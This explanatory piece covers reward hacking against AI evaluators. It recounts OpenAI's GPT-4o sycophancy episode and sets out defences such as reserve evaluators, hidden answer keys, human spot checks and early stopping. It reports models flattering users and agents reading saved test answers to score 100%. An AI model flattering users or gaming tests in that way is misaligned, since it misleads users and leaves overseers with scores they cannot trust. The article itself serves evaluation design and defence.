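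The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also made the sycophancy worse.

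Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the test results and the users' responses, despite the expert testers' impressions.

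The user trial was a weak check because it shared a bias with the training. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model partly on such ratings. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to flattery, the model would score better in the trial because of the fault that the training had introduced. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

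OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block releases over behavioural problems even when test results were good. These accounts are OpenAI's own early assessment and contain no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

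### Keeping an evaluator in reserve

The simplest safeguard is an evaluator that isn't used for selection or training. If the manager uses it to choose between versions, the selection effect will apply to it as well. It should also rely on different evidence. In Zhou's experiment, training against one Qwen model raised the share of wrong answers that a Llama judge accepted from 48% to 57%. A panel that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma to agree still accepted 55% of them. The hidden answer key wasn't affected. For a help desk, the nearest equivalents to an answer key are the order records and the returns policy, which show whether a claim is true however well the agent words it.

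The agent must not have access to the test answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes agents that found saved answers among the files they could open. On six sets of tests, the runs in which agents found the answers all scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35% and 89%.

People should also check new replies at regular points during training. Suppose the judge's score for A climbs from 72% to 84% while the true rate stays at 70%. If annotators label 300 replies before training and 300 after, the change in their acceptance rate has a standard deviation of 3.7 points, so they would probably notice that A hadn't improved by 12 points. The change in the judge's errors would be even clearer, because it would accept 27 of about 90 bad replies before training and 63 of about 90 after. The annotators need the returns policy and enough time to use it, since Wen's team found that training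 can also make wrong answers more convincing to hurried people.

If the judge's score keeps rising but human verdicts don't improve, the developer should stop training and go back to an earlier version. A common alternative is to penalise the agent for moving too far from its starting point. In Gao's experiments, this had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, so the developer still needs to know when to stop. If the developer uses human labels to choose the stopping point, the final score should come from a new batch of labels.

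A better judging procedure can also prevent some of the damage. When Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the one it was given, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72% to 1%, and the share stayed at zero when Zhou used this procedure for training. The shop's judge could read the customer's message and the policy, write down what a correct reply must contain, and only then look at the agent's reply. This should work for questions such as whether a customer can return a kettle after 45 days. It offers less protection when judging tone, which has no definite answer to commit to.

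Developers can also retrain the evaluator on human judgements of the agent's latest replies, so that it learns to penalise faults it had been rewarding. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round of retraining brings a smaller gain than the last.
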